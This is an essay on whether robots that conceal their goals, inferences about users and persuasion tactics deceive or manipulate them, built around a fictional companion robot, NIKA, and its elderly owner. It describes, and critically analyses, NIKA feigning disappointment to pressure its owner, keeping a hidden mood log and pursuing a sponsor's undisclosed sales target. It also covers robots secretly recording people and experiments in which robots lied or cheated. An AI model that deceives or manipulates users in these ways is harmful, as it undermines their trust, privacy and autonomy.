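# Whether hiding a robot's goals and decisions from its users is manipulation, and how to design transparency

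## What robots hide from their users, and why usability design recommends it

The software in a home robot turns camera images into a map of the living room and estimates who is speaking and whether this is a good moment to interrupt. Designers deliberately hide most of this computation because people find a robot easier to use when they do not have to follow how it works. But hiding it can also prevent users from knowing the robot's goals, what its software has inferred about them, and how it is steering their behaviour. Whether this is manipulation is disputed, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, though most place it somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion.

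In *Should my robot know what's best for me?*, Fronemann, Pollmann and Loh (2021) invented two scenes between a companion robot called NIKA and its 82-year-old owner, Frank. They designed the scenes according to standard usability advice, then examined them from an ethical point of view. Frank is a composite drawn from interviews with older people in a retirement community and a multigenerational house. NIKA is fictional, so the scenes cannot show how a real person like Frank would react, but they do show in unusual detail how a robot would behave if its designers followed that advice faithfully.

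### Robots, goals and premises

*Robotics* (2021), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". "Manipulation" here means handling objects. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks from the robot's current state and sensing, without human intervention. The control system counts as part of the robot, so software that estimates Frank's mood is as much a part of NIKA as its wheels or eyes. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), keeps the same definition.

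A robot's goal is the outcome its programming steers it towards, whether the user, the designer, the operating company or a training process set that goal. A premise is any data, inference or assumption on which the robot bases a decision. Many premises are about the user. The decision process is the series of steps from goals and premises to an action. In Frank's case, the goal might be to keep him mentally fit. The premises might include that he likes games and tends to refuse them before noon, and the decision process would then lead the robot to invite him to play in the afternoon.

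ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve the goals. Efficiency compares the results with the time, effort, money and materials used, and satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet her needs and expectations. Usability in this sense is broader than "ease-of-use". A robot that led Frank effortlessly to an outcome he never wanted would be easy to use but not usable by him, at least if the specified goals are his own. They may not be, because the 2018 edition allows organisational outcomes as well as personal ones and someone has to choose which goals to specify.

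Fronemann and colleagues use the term "seamless interaction" for the combined effect of good usability and a pleasant user experience, where using the robot takes little effort, attention or knowledge.

Transparency has no settled definition. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that defines it as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. In the paper's care robot example, a user can ask the robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell. *Towards Transparent Ethical AI* (2025) emphasizes how a robot makes decisions, including the input data, the algorithms and the reasoning behind the result. Neither definition mentions goals,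 although a robot's goal is surely among the causes of what it does. For a case like Frank's, it is useful to define transparency broadly, as the degree to which users can find out and understand what a robot is doing, what its goal is and what premises it is acting on.

### Six principles that pull in two directions

Fronemann and colleagues took six design principles from the standard usability literature by Jakob Nielsen, Ben Shneiderman, Donald Norman and others. These works dealt mainly with conventional software. A robot has a body, moves around the house and starts conversations, so the principles needed some adapting. Some favour showing the user more and others less.

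| Principle | What it asks of the robot's designer | Which way it pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of use | Let anyone succeed without expert knowledge, if need be by having the robot adjust itself to the person | Towards hiding, since the adjusting goes on without the user |
| Low cognitive load | Help people take in information through pictures and repetition, combine sensor readings for them, and leave out what they do not need for the task | Mostly towards hiding |
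| Consistency | Express the same action or output in the same way every time | Towards showing, since the user learns what to expect |
| Feedback | Keep the robot's status visible and clarify how it processes what the user says or does | Towards showing |
| Error prevention | Remove the conditions in which users go wrong, so that nobody has to troubleshoot alone | Mostly towards hiding, since fewer choices reach the user |
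| Simple conceptual model | Match the robot's looks and behaviour to its real abilities, and give novices an easy picture of how it works | Both ways: honest looks, hidden workings |

The problem comes from the advice in the last row. In principles they revise later in the paper, Fronemann and colleagues recommend that designers hide complex internal processes, such as sensor data analysis and algorithmic inference, from non-experts to help them form a simple picture of the robot. This advice is in tension with the feedback principle, which asks designers to clarify the robot's internal information processing.

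A designer can reconcile the two up to a point by showing the status and hiding the mechanism. A light that means "listening" gives Frank feedback without explaining speech recognition to him. But "algorithmic inference" covers more than mechanisms such as recognizing the word Frank just said. It also covers concluding from weeks of refusals that he is in no mood for a quiz in the morning, which is a claim about Frank that he might want to dispute.

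The principle of low cognitive load has a similar gap. Designers who follow it leave out whatever the user doesn't need to complete a task. Frank needs very little information to complete a quiz, but he would need more to decide whether he wants to play quizzes at all, or for whose benefit. ISO distinguishes goals from tasks, which it defines as sets of activities undertaken to achieve a goal. A designer who selects information by its use for the task will therefore leave out most of the information about the goal, even without wanting to deceive anyone.

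Whether error prevention is harmless depends on what counts as an error. ISO's definition of a use error includes any action by the user, or failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended. Read literally, that includes Frank saying no. Few usability engineers would read it that way, but the literal reading matters here because NIKA's log lists his refusals as undesired reactions.

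### Why designers hide the workings

Usability design has good reasons for recommending that robots hide their workings, starting with the needs of the people who will live with them. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), which describes the design of a robot cat for older adults, points out that nearly three in ten older Americans live alone, and that technology meant to simplify their lives often leaves them anxious and feeling incompetent. Fronemann and colleagues add that people with little experience of technology hesitate to keep using a robot partly because they do not trust themselves to deal with its errors. If a companion robot began by explaining its sensors, these users would probably stop using it, and it could then do nothing to support their autonomy.

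Users also have limited attention. Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, advises in its ten design heuristics that interfaces leave out irrelevant information, because every extra item makes the relevant ones harder to notice. If NIKA narrated how it avoids the coffee table, even accurately, Frank might miss the one sentence he needed to hear. The advice to combine sensor readings follows the same reasoning. It goes back to a 2004 guideline by Drury and colleagues, meant to spare people who control robots from having to piece the readings together in their heads.

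Winfield and colleagues give further reasons for hiding information from users, although they are arguing for transparency. A naive user does not need the understanding that a repair engineer needs, though she may need explanations of things the engineer finds obvious. Keeping a system's workings secret is often the first defence against attackers. Explanations can leak personal data. For example, a toy robot might reveal something about the child who owns it when it explains its behaviour. The mere presence of an explanation can also mislead, and Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

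No system reveals everything, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, following Inman and Ribes. The observation comes from the literature on "seamful" design, which brings selected "seams" into view. Seams are the places where the parts of a system meet and its limits show, and a designer always chooses which to show and which to hide. This supports treating hiding as a normal part of design, but it also means that a designer who hides something has made a choice and can fairly be asked to defend it.

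Most of these reasons apply best to hiding a robot's technical workings. They are weaker when the robot hides an assumption about the user or the overall goal of the interaction, and research on seams in design gives some grounds for worry about those cases. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) grants that hiding an AI system's workings can make it seamless and easy to use, but warns that users may then accept its output uncritically. It gives the example of home Wi-Fi, where people who have never seen a map of the weak spots can reasonably expect perfect coverage. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a literature review, reports that researchers often blame a lack of friction in recommendation systems for a mismatch between what users prefer and what they do. Both papers discuss AI interfaces in general, and they describe what can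 happen, not how often it happens in homes with robots.

Older people can want both ease and explanation from a robot. Participants in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, wanted the furniture to announce what it was about to do and why, and to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. They also welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or during routines such as taking medication. In *Beyond Companionship* (2025), a study of robotic pets, participants wanted interaction to be intuitive for people unfamiliar with complex technology. The study concludes from one participant's remark about learning that users would need introduction, reminders and support over time, not just a simple interface on the first day. These are stated preferences about imagined or early designs, and people may not tolerate in daily use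 what they ask for in a study. Still, they don't support the idea that novices want to know as little as possible.

### Frank and NIKA

In the first scene, NIKA arrives at Frank's house. Frank has been a widower for more than six years and has managed well, but the house and daily chores are getting harder and he is becoming forgetful. His daughter Rachel suggested the robot, and he agreed. The instruction manual in the box includes the terms and conditions, which Frank accepts just by switching the robot on.

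NIKA starts talking to Frank, and the software creates a user profile and fills it in as they chat. Frank has no menus to learn and hardly any way to make a mistake. The greeting also serves as feedback, because it implies that the robot is now active and has begun to collect information about him. The set-up doesn't explain when or why the sensors are running, and NIKA never asks separately for permission to store what they record. Fronemann and colleagues judge the scene by the six principles and find it very pleasant and convenient. They credit its simple conceptual model to NIKA's simulation of a human partner, which is a little odd because they also warn against raising expectations of sophisticated human behaviour.

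The second scene is about brain training. Frank's profile records that it would do him good and that he likes games. NIKA has a database of suitable games and can act as a fellow player, an opponent or a coach. Its software has found from earlier data that Frank is not a morning person, so NIKA schedules its invitations for the afternoon. It always gives the same beep as it approaches.

This time Frank declines. NIKA first tries logical arguments. When those fail, it uses its face and voice to imitate a deeply disappointed, sad person. After every such encounter, the software records the time, Frank's activity level and mood, the motivational strategy it used, and whether he played. It then uses these records to update his profile and write new rules for when and how to approach him next.

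The designers' stated aim throughout is Frank's long-term wellbeing, and the scene spares him from having to remember his exercise or choose a method. The authors later reject the sad face on ethical grounds, but the basic set-up is still plausible. *Personal Quizmaster* (2020) describes a quiz game in which a real robot, MiRo, acts as quizmaster and behaves either like an empathic coach or like a provocative challenger, as part of an effort to tailor the interaction to each user.

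### Four test cases

"NIKA hides its decision-making from Frank" could describe very different situations, because "hiding" covers everything from never mentioning a fact to taking steps to keep Frank from discovering it. Three of the cases below come from the two scenes. The sponsor case is an invented variation that does not appear in the work of Fronemann and colleagues.

1. **Sensor fusion.** NIKA hides how it combines the readings of its cameras, microphones and other sensors into a single estimate of, say, where Frank is standing. The hidden thing is a technical part of the decision process. Whether the camera is on, and what happens to the pictures, are separate facts, and the case assumes that Frank knows them.

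2. **The mood log.** NIKA hides the record of moods, activity levels and past refusals behind its well-timed invitations. Here Frank is missing a premise about himself. He notices only that the robot tends to turn up at a good moment, and if the log is wrong about him he has no occasion to correct it. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of privacy concerns about social robots in the home, about half of the participants said they were interested in knowing what kinds of information such a robot can collect and learn about them. A designer therefore cannot assume that users do not care, or that all of them do.

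3. **The sad face.** Frank sees the face perfectly well. What NIKA hides is that its software chose the expression in order to get him to comply, after argument had failed. The missing piece is again part of the decision process, but unlike the arithmetic of sensor fusion it concerns how the robot is working on Frank. The goal may be one he shares, since he might well want to keep his mind active and simply not feel like it today.

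4. **The sponsor's target.** Suppose that a company selling puzzle subscriptions pays NIKA's operator, and that the software now has a sales target alongside Frank's mental fitness. The quizzes are real and may do him good, but NIKA chooses games and moments partly to lead him towards a purchase, and neither the robot nor the manual mentions the arrangement. This time the hidden thing is a goal, and it belongs to someone else. The beep, the friendly voice and the afternoon timing can all stay as they were, so Frank would find this version just as easy to use as the original.

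## Judging whether the concealment deceives

The philosopher Thomas Carson distinguishes withholding information, which is failing to offer it, from concealing it, which is doing something to stop a person from discovering it. NIKA's designers withhold the mood log if the robot never brings it up. They conceal it if they leave it off the screen where Frank can view his profile, or if they script the robot to change the subject when he asks why it always turns up after lunch. Neither is enough for deception, which Carson roughly defines as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, because a person can lack information without believing anything false.

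Designers can still deceive users by saying nothing. *RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, summarises the work of the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan on this point. They distinguish deceiving by commission, where the deceiver actively changes what the target believes, from deceiving by omission, where the deceiver passively lets it happen. Suppose Frank assumes that NIKA forgets each chat when it ends. If the designers know that most users assume this and say nothing, they are letting a false belief stand because it suits them. If Frank has never thought about whether NIKA keeps his chats, he doesn't know about the log, but nobody has deceived him about it yet.

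Whether a silence misleads depends largely on what the listener has reason to expect. According to the philosopher of language Paul Grice, people in conversation normally expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Leaving something out of an answer can therefore work like a denial. If Frank asks what NIKA remembers about him, and the reply lists his favourite games and his daughter's birthday, he will conclude that the list is more or less complete. If NIKA remembers much more, the answer misleads him even though each item is true. A role can create the same expectation even when nobody asks a question. Patients expect a doctor to tell them if she owns the clinic she is sending them to, so if she doesn't mention it, they will assume she has no stake in it.

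Hiding can also take forms other than silence. *Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, 2025), a systematic review of experiments on deception in human-robot interaction (HRI), draws on an older scheme by Bell and Whaley that divides hiding into masking, repackaging and dazzling. Masking makes something unseen, as a dark plastic cover does with a camera lens. Repackaging disguises it, for example by presenting a sales pitch as a quiz. Dazzling buries it in confusion, as a long manual that nobody reads might do.

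### Signals, norms and ulterior ends

The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell also start from what people expect of each other. In a 2017 book chapter, they argued that social robots will need some ability to deceive. On their account, every conversation has standing norms, such as "be truthful" or "be polite", and a speaker deceives by breaking those norms for an ulterior motive, a goal that overrides them. A speaker can deceive even with true statements by paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. By contrast, a friend who reads your bad poem and replies that you must have put a lot of work into it is being evasive, but she stays within what people expect of such conversations.

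Isaac told Gizmodo in an interview about the chapter that "deception" is a loaded term because people tend to use it only for acts they already disapprove of. As an example of deception that does some good, he pointed to colleagues who feign interest in each other's sports teams. He also imagined a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best stay silent, while one that can lie might send the murderer the wrong way. Bridewell brought up Ash, the android in the film *Alien*, which doesn't lie to the crew about their mission but withholds the company's secret orders, which treat the crew as expendable. For Bridewell, this suggests that being truthful is not the same as being moral. It also gives designers reason to doubt that NIKA is acceptable as long as everything it says is true.

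These examples make a decent but fairly narrow case for some deception. The murderer has no claim to the truth, and the colleague with the sports team loses very little. Frank has a claim to know what happens in his own living room, and he may lose more. Bridewell also argued that nothing forces people to believe what they hear, since they can weigh its source, context and content. That is fair when Frank hears a statement he can doubt, but it doesn't help him much when he doesn't know there is anything to weigh.

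The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), builds on this account but finds it incomplete, because it concentrates on speech and robots can also mislead by how they look and move. He proposes that robotic deception occurs when three conditions hold together:

1. The robot uses a signal, which can be a speech act or a humanlike cue such as a glance.
2. The way it uses the signal violates the expectations or norms that people usually attach to it, most often because the signal is false or misleading.
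3. The violation serves an ulterior end, which belongs either to the robot itself or to some third party.

The third condition does not require the robot to have a mind. Danaher points out that even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" to produce. The more important issue is whose goal that is. It may be the manufacturer's, or one that a sophisticated robot has picked up in training. He therefore recommends always asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve, which he calls the Cyrano de Bergerac question. In Edmond Rostand's play, Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of his better-looking colleague Christian, and Roxane falls in love believing that Christian wrote them. The user of a companion robot is in a similar position, because somebody else has always helped shape what it says, and the important question is whether the user could trust that person if she knew about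 him.

Danaher then sorts deceptions by what the signal is about. In *external state deception*, the signal concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a diagnostic robot that gives a patient a misleading picture of her health to tempt her into unnecessary treatment. In *superficial state deception*, the signal suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as eyes that seem to look at you but cannot see. In *hidden state deception*, the signal obscures a capacity or inner state that the robot does have. Danaher thinks the same ethical rules cover external state deception by people and by robots. He doubts that superficial state deception is usually deception, and he regards hidden state deception as the most serious kind.

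### The robot that looks away

His main example of hidden state deception comes from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski and colleagues. A social robot turns its eyes away from the user while a concealed video camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording her. The signal is the averted gaze. A person who looks away has stopped watching, or is at least pretending to, so the user may feel free to get changed or open her bank statements. The camera violates that expectation, and the recording serves some further end, perhaps helping a company learn about her shopping habits. All three conditions hold even though the robot has not spoken, and they would still hold if its eyes were working cameras that really had turned away.

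If the robot were a box with no eyes and the same camera in plain view, the user might still not know what happens to the pictures, but there would be no gaze to make her think she is unobserved. She might have good reason to complain about her privacy, but her complaint would be about withheld information rather than deception. Designers who give a robot eyes take on an obligation to make them signal roughly what people expect eyes to signal.

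Danaher has no doubt that the averted gaze is deceptive. Whether it is wrong depends at first on its ulterior purpose, and he borrows Isaac and Bridewell's rule that a greater good may justify the deception. He finds it hard to see a greater good when a company is collecting marketing data. He can more easily imagine one when a government is trying to prevent a terrorist attack, though all the usual objections to surveillance would still apply.

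He then argues that this rule is too lenient for companion robots, because deceiving their users in this way is often a betrayal. He relies on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin and thick relations. A market exchange is thin because the contract sets most of the duties, which end with it. Family and friendship are thick relations, held together by a shared history and a sense of belonging, and the people in them owe each other loyalty. Betrayal "unglues" a thick relation by giving someone good reason to reconsider what it meant. It typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

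Manufacturers market companion robots for the roles that thick relations fill, and Danaher argues that the manufacturers should not escape the duties of those roles just because the companion is a machine. A robot can also come to share in a person's life by joking with her and helping her over the years. If it does, secretly recording her for somebody else's benefit breaks the loyalty it has led her to expect, and a wider benefit no longer excuses the recording so easily. The manufacturer cannot reply that the robot was loyal to its maker, because the maker took no part in the shared life that created the duty.

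Danaher expects many people to resist the idea that Frank could have a thick relation with NIKA. Margalit himself suggests at one point that such relations are uniquely human. There is also some evidence that people hold robots to a more consequentialist standard than they hold humans to, which might make them more tolerant of a robot's deception for a good cause. Danaher replies that this evidence comes from trolley-style dilemmas, which are far removed from life with a companion, and that it describes what people expect, not what they should expect.

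Danaher also mentions a less ambitious route, in which lawmakers could extend fiduciary-like duties of loyalty to the companies that make and run companion robots. The law already requires fiduciaries such as lawyers to be loyal to their clients, without assuming that they are friends. Danaher worries that this approach would cover too few cases and overlook the good that close relations with robots might do. But it has a clear advantage for judging a case like Frank's, because it doesn't depend on whether a robot can be a friend.

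### Whether a simulated feeling deceives

Danaher's betrayal argument depends on robots' displays of feeling counting as genuine in some sense. If every show of affection by a robot is fake, there is no real relation to betray, an irony he acknowledges. His position puts him at odds with the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who objects that a robot that cries, laughs or expresses concern tricks people into thinking the relationship is mutual. In her view, simulated thinking may be a kind of thinking, but "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love".

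Danaher answers with a theory of evidence he calls *ethical behaviourism*, which leaves open what feelings are. Nobody has direct access to anyone else's inner life. Danaher's partner can judge whether he loves her only by what he says and does, and nobody thinks this makes her belief unfounded. He argues that the same standard should apply to robots, at least when we decide how to treat them, and that neither biology nor having a brain outweighs behaviour as evidence. He points to people who lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave much like anyone else, and whose expressions of feeling we take at face value.

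The theory is stricter than it sounds because it requires behaviour to be complete and consistent. Painted eyes, for example, are not evidence that a robot can see. A robot that sometimes shows affection and at other times acts against its user's interests may be what Danaher calls a "false friend", and people can discover this from its behaviour without investigating whether it lacks some inner state.

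Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whom he discusses as partial allies, go further. They treat emotional expressions as a way for two parties to coordinate, so a cue counts as honest if it helps them coordinate. They argue that people respond to such cues automatically, without needing any false belief about what is inside the machine.

Some critics still object. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) call artificial selfhood, at present, "an explicit lie". They grade robots and AI systems by what the systems claim to be. A level 0 system makes no claim to be humanlike. A level 1 system has some humanlike features but keeps reminding the user that it is a machine, and they think this should be the standard for most uses. A level 2 system talks as if it had its own aims, like an exercise coach that announces "I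 believe in you!" A level 3 system claims emotions or a lasting self, which they would allow only in rare life-or-death cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. NIKA's look of deep disappointment is probably level 3, and a missed brain-training session doesn't meet that condition.

Neither side can prove the other wrong about what a robot feels, but they may not need to in order to judge NIKA's sad face. If the sadness appears only when Frank refuses and vanishes as soon as he picks up the quiz, it does not fit the rest of the robot's behaviour and fails Danaher's own test of consistency. However, a designer could pass the test by making NIKA look sad all afternoon, which suggests that consistency is not quite enough to rule out deception.

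Writers also disagree about whether deception must be intentional. Carson's definition requires intention, but some critics of social robots argue that deception can happen without anyone meaning it to. A moth's colouring fools birds although the moth has no plan. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, even though the toymaker only wanted to make a toy. On this view, deception depends on the false belief of the person deceived. Babel and colleagues likewise count humanlike design as deceptive, whether intended or not, once it extends to claims of humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. Esposito and colleagues, by contrast, limit their review to deliberate deception. They hold that a robot is only ever an instrument of deception and that the people who develop it bear the responsibility.

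Danaher takes a middle position. He does not require a conscious plan, but the misleading signal must serve some end, so a doll mistaken for a baby would probably not meet his conditions. The choice of definition matters for NIKA because its software writes its own rules about how to approach Frank and could arrive at a misleading tactic that no designer thought of. That tactic would not count as deception if deception required a deceiver with a plan. But if a false belief were enough, designers would be responsible for every misunderstanding, including a user's belief that their vacuum cleaner is fond of them. It seems sensible to look at what users believe when deciding what to fix, and at who knew and who benefited when deciding whom to blame.

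### What people judge to be deceptive

Philosophers' categories are useful to a designer only if users see things in a similar way. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three types on 498 people, recruited online through Prolific, whose average age was 37. Each participant read one of three short stories.

In the story about external state deception, a robot helps care for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. When she asks when her husband will be home, it answers that he will be there soon, although he died about three years ago. In the hidden state story, a robot housekeeper records video as it cleans a rented holiday home, without the knowledge of Alex, a guest staying there. In the superficial state story, a robot in a home goods shop helps a worker named Anita carry a couch and complains that it will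 be sore tomorrow. Anita tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take its place.

| Story | Called the behaviour deceptive | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Mean approval (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to Maria (external state) | 93 of 169 (55%) | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Secret recording of Alex (hidden state) | 117 of 161 (73%) | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complaint of soreness to Anita (superficial state) | 92 of 166 (55%) | 60.4 | −39.3 |

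Participants judged the secret recording most harshly, as Danaher would expect. They found the false answer to Maria about as deceptive as the complaint of soreness, but on average they approved of the false answer and disapproved of the complaint. People could therefore call an act deceptive without condemning it, which fits Isaac and Bridewell's account. When Rosero and colleagues asked for justifications, 58% of the people who read about Maria gave one of the common reasons, such as sparing her pain. Only 24% did so for the recording, usually mentioning security or checks on the cleaning, and 58 people said nothing justified it.

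The results fit Danaher's view of simulated feeling less well. He thinks such displays usually aren't deceptive, but more than half of the readers called the complaint of soreness deceptive. Because experts are so divided, Rosero and colleagues had predicted that more people would be unsure about this story than about the others, but they found no significant difference.

Readers also considered a version of the Cyrano question without prompting from Danaher. When asked whether anyone else had been deceptive, 111 of the 161 people who read about Alex named the property's owner or manager, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In the other two stories, at least three quarters of the readers named only the robot.

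The study has limits, most of which Rosero and colleagues acknowledge. It used only one story for each type of deception, and the stories differ in much more than that. Alex loses privacy in a bedroom or bathroom, while the robot in Maria's house is trying to spare her grief, so the ratings may reflect the harm and the motive as much as the kind of state that the robot hides or fakes. Only about 60% of those who read about Alex explicitly named the recording when asked which behaviour they had been judging. Participants also read about a robot rather than living with one. Alex's story is still useful for Frank's case because the housekeeping robot never says or does anything to suggest that it isn't filming. Its only misleading signal is its role as a cleaner, yet most readers still judged it deceptive.

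Esposito and colleagues found 16 studies from 2010 to 2023 in which robots deceived the participants themselves. The studies had 2,663 participants in total, more than half of them in a single study. Deception generally reduced trust. People trusted a robot less after it gave them wrong suggestions in a memory card game, or denied its own mistake and blamed them for it. In a driving simulation, a robot assistant lied about police on the road, and trust fell once people found out, whatever kind of apology it offered.

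Other results suggest the opposite. Players found a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors more engaging than an honest one. In another study, people did more exercise repetitions with a robot that expressed feelings or shared their preferences than with a socially neutral one. Most thought the robot was either not deceptive or deceptive in an acceptable way, and many of them reasoned that it was only a machine. When a robot praised older adults with a "happy-surprise" gesture even after wrong answers on a task combining movement and thinking, their performance did not improve, but they reported a lower workload.

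How people interpret a deception also seems to matter. Players said the rock-paper-scissors robot wanted to win when it changed its hand gesture after seeing theirs, but they tended to blame a fault when it only announced the wrong result. A user who mistakes a misleading signal for a glitch may keep trusting whoever programmed the robot.

The studies were too different for Esposito and colleagues to pool their results, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. They also note that experimenters have mostly studied lies and misleading cues, and seldom strategic omission or concealment. So there is least evidence on cases like the mood log, where the robot gives no false information. Designers should be careful about being reassured by experiments with cheating game partners, especially since Frank may not be able to laugh off a secret file about his moods the way a player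 can laugh off a lost round.

### The people behind the machine

The readers who blamed the owner of Alex's holiday home raised a concern that also applies to real robots. Rosero and colleagues recount a case that *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022. iRobot was testing new software on Roomba J7 vacuum cleaners in people's homes, and the robots took pictures of young children and of someone on the toilet. Contract workers labelled the pictures for use as training data, and some later leaked to social media groups. iRobot confirmed that the people in the tests had consented to image collection in their user agreements.

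This does not obviously meet Danaher's conditions, because a vacuum cleaner has no eyes to avert and the company did disclose the recording somewhere. The agreement also matters a lot if the relation is thin, as it presumably is with a vacuum cleaner. Still, the robot's role as a cleaner is a signal of sorts, and few people would guess from it that strangers might look at pictures of their bathroom. Frank, who agreed to NIKA's terms just by switching it on, is even less likely to know who sees what its camera records, though the designers could truthfully say they had told him.

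The same problem would be more serious if a person were operating the robot at that moment. Suppose that NIKA cannot yet carry a tray safely, and that an employee in a distant office takes over its arms and cameras whenever Frank asks for tea. The robot keeps its synthetic voice and still says "I". Frank might not mind a machine seeing him in his pyjamas, but he would behave differently if he knew that a stranger was watching. The voice and unchanged manner would mislead him about who is making the decisions. By Danaher's conditions, this would be hidden state deception if the company relied on the voice to maintain the impression of an autonomous machine. A clear notice whenever an operator connects would remove most of the problem, even if Frank never learned how the remote control works.

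Hiding such a person could also shield them from blame. Rosero and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast in which students received harsh feedback while studying for an exam. The students blamed a pre-programmed AI agent less than an avatar they believed was a human responding live from another room. If people react similarly at home, Frank could accept worse treatment from an operator he takes for software than he would from someone he knew was a person, and complain about it less.

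### Frank's four cases

Danaher's third condition does little to distinguish NIKA's four cases, since almost everything a robot does serves some purpose. Telling them apart therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which is hard to apply because people have not lived with companion robots long enough to settle what the robots' signals should mean. Until they do, a designer has to borrow norms from the nearest human role, such as a friend, a coach or a salesperson, and check whether users expect the robot to follow them.

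**Sensor fusion** is the easy case. When NIKA turns towards Frank, the movement correctly signals that it has located him, so he has no false belief about this. The designers withhold only the technical detail of how NIKA combines camera and microphone readings, which no reasonable norm requires a companion to explain. This judgment would change if NIKA's gaze suggested that it could perceive only what was in front of it while its microphones covered the whole house, but Frank is assumed to know about the sensors.

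**The mood log** is harder to judge. The signal is a friendly invitation at a good moment. A considerate friend also remembers that Frank is grumpy before noon and calls later, so good timing alone breaks no norm. But friends do not usually keep a dated record of every refusal and of which approach worked. If Frank takes the timing for tact or luck, the designers are benefiting from his mistake. As long as NIKA just doesn't mention the log, this looks like withholding, with a risk of deception by omission if the designers know what users wrongly assume. It becomes plain deception if Frank asks how the robot knew he was free and it answers that it was a lucky guess. Leaving the log out of a page headed "What NIKA knows about you" would have much the same effect.

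**The sad face** meets all three conditions on the most natural reading. A sad face normally expresses how someone feels about what has just happened, but the software selected this one to get Frank to comply. It may mislead him in two ways. It suggests that NIKA is sad, which Turkle would call a trick and Danaher might not. It also looks like a reaction when it is a chosen means of persuasion. This second false impression is hidden state deception, whatever one thinks about robot feelings. The ulterior end may be good for Frank, which could affect whether the deception is excusable, but it is still deception. If Frank knows that the face is a routine and plays along, it no longer deceives him.

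**The sponsor's target** is deceptive even if everything NIKA says is true and every quiz does Frank good. An invitation from a companion or a coach normally implies that she thinks the activity is good for you, and people expect her to mention it if she earns a commission. NIKA's invitations imply the same thing, but a sales target is partly behind them. The Cyrano question gets an awkward answer, because the motives behind the friendly voice belong partly to a company Frank has never heard of. The target is also the closest of the four to betrayal in Danaher's sense, because a third party profits from Frank's trust in the robot. Mentioning "commercial partners" in the manual would change little, since Frank would still hear each invitation as advice from someone on his side.

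## Judging whether the concealment manipulates

A tactic can work on people it doesn't deceive. Frank may know that NIKA's sad face is a routine, still find it hard to disappoint the robot, and sit down to a quiz he didn't want. Whether the robot or its designers have manipulated him depends on which account of manipulation is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, latest revision March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics that people readily call manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips, exaggeration and the threat to sulk. Some trick the target and others pressure her, and a definition that fits tricks well tends to fit pressure badly. Most philosophers also separate what manipulation is from whether it can be permissible, so calling something manipulation doesn't by itself condemn it.

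### Influence that the target cannot see

The best-known account in digital ethics, *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018), holds that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. On this account, an influence is hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. A mood log that Frank could open with one tap would therefore not be hidden, even if he never looked. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), an article by the same three authors, adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in people's decision-making.

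The account works best for influences that would fail if people noticed them. Suppose NIKA's software detects that Frank agrees to a quiz more often when the robot mentions his daughter, Rachel, just beforehand. He enjoys hearing about her and doesn't realize the remark is connected to the quiz. If he knew, the remark would probably stop working.

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the account but also credits it with separating manipulation from persuasion and coercion. If Frank sees exactly how someone is influencing him and willingly goes along, it is hard to say what is wrong with the influence. If he sees it and cannot resist, it starts to look like coercion. An influence he cannot see fits neither description.

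*You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft by the philosopher Anne Barnhill, gives the best counterexample, an open guilt trip. In the version she later published, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may understand what Mike is doing. People often know that someone is using their guilt or pity to influence them, and act on the feeling anyway.

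Klenk adds the digital example of Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting who has never planned to have children. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her decision. A defender of the view that manipulation is hidden influence could reply that Zaire doesn't really see how the advertisements affect her feelings. Others, such as Radim Belohrad, say that the hidden element is the manipulator's intention. Neither reply helps much with Mike's case, because his method and intention are both plain.

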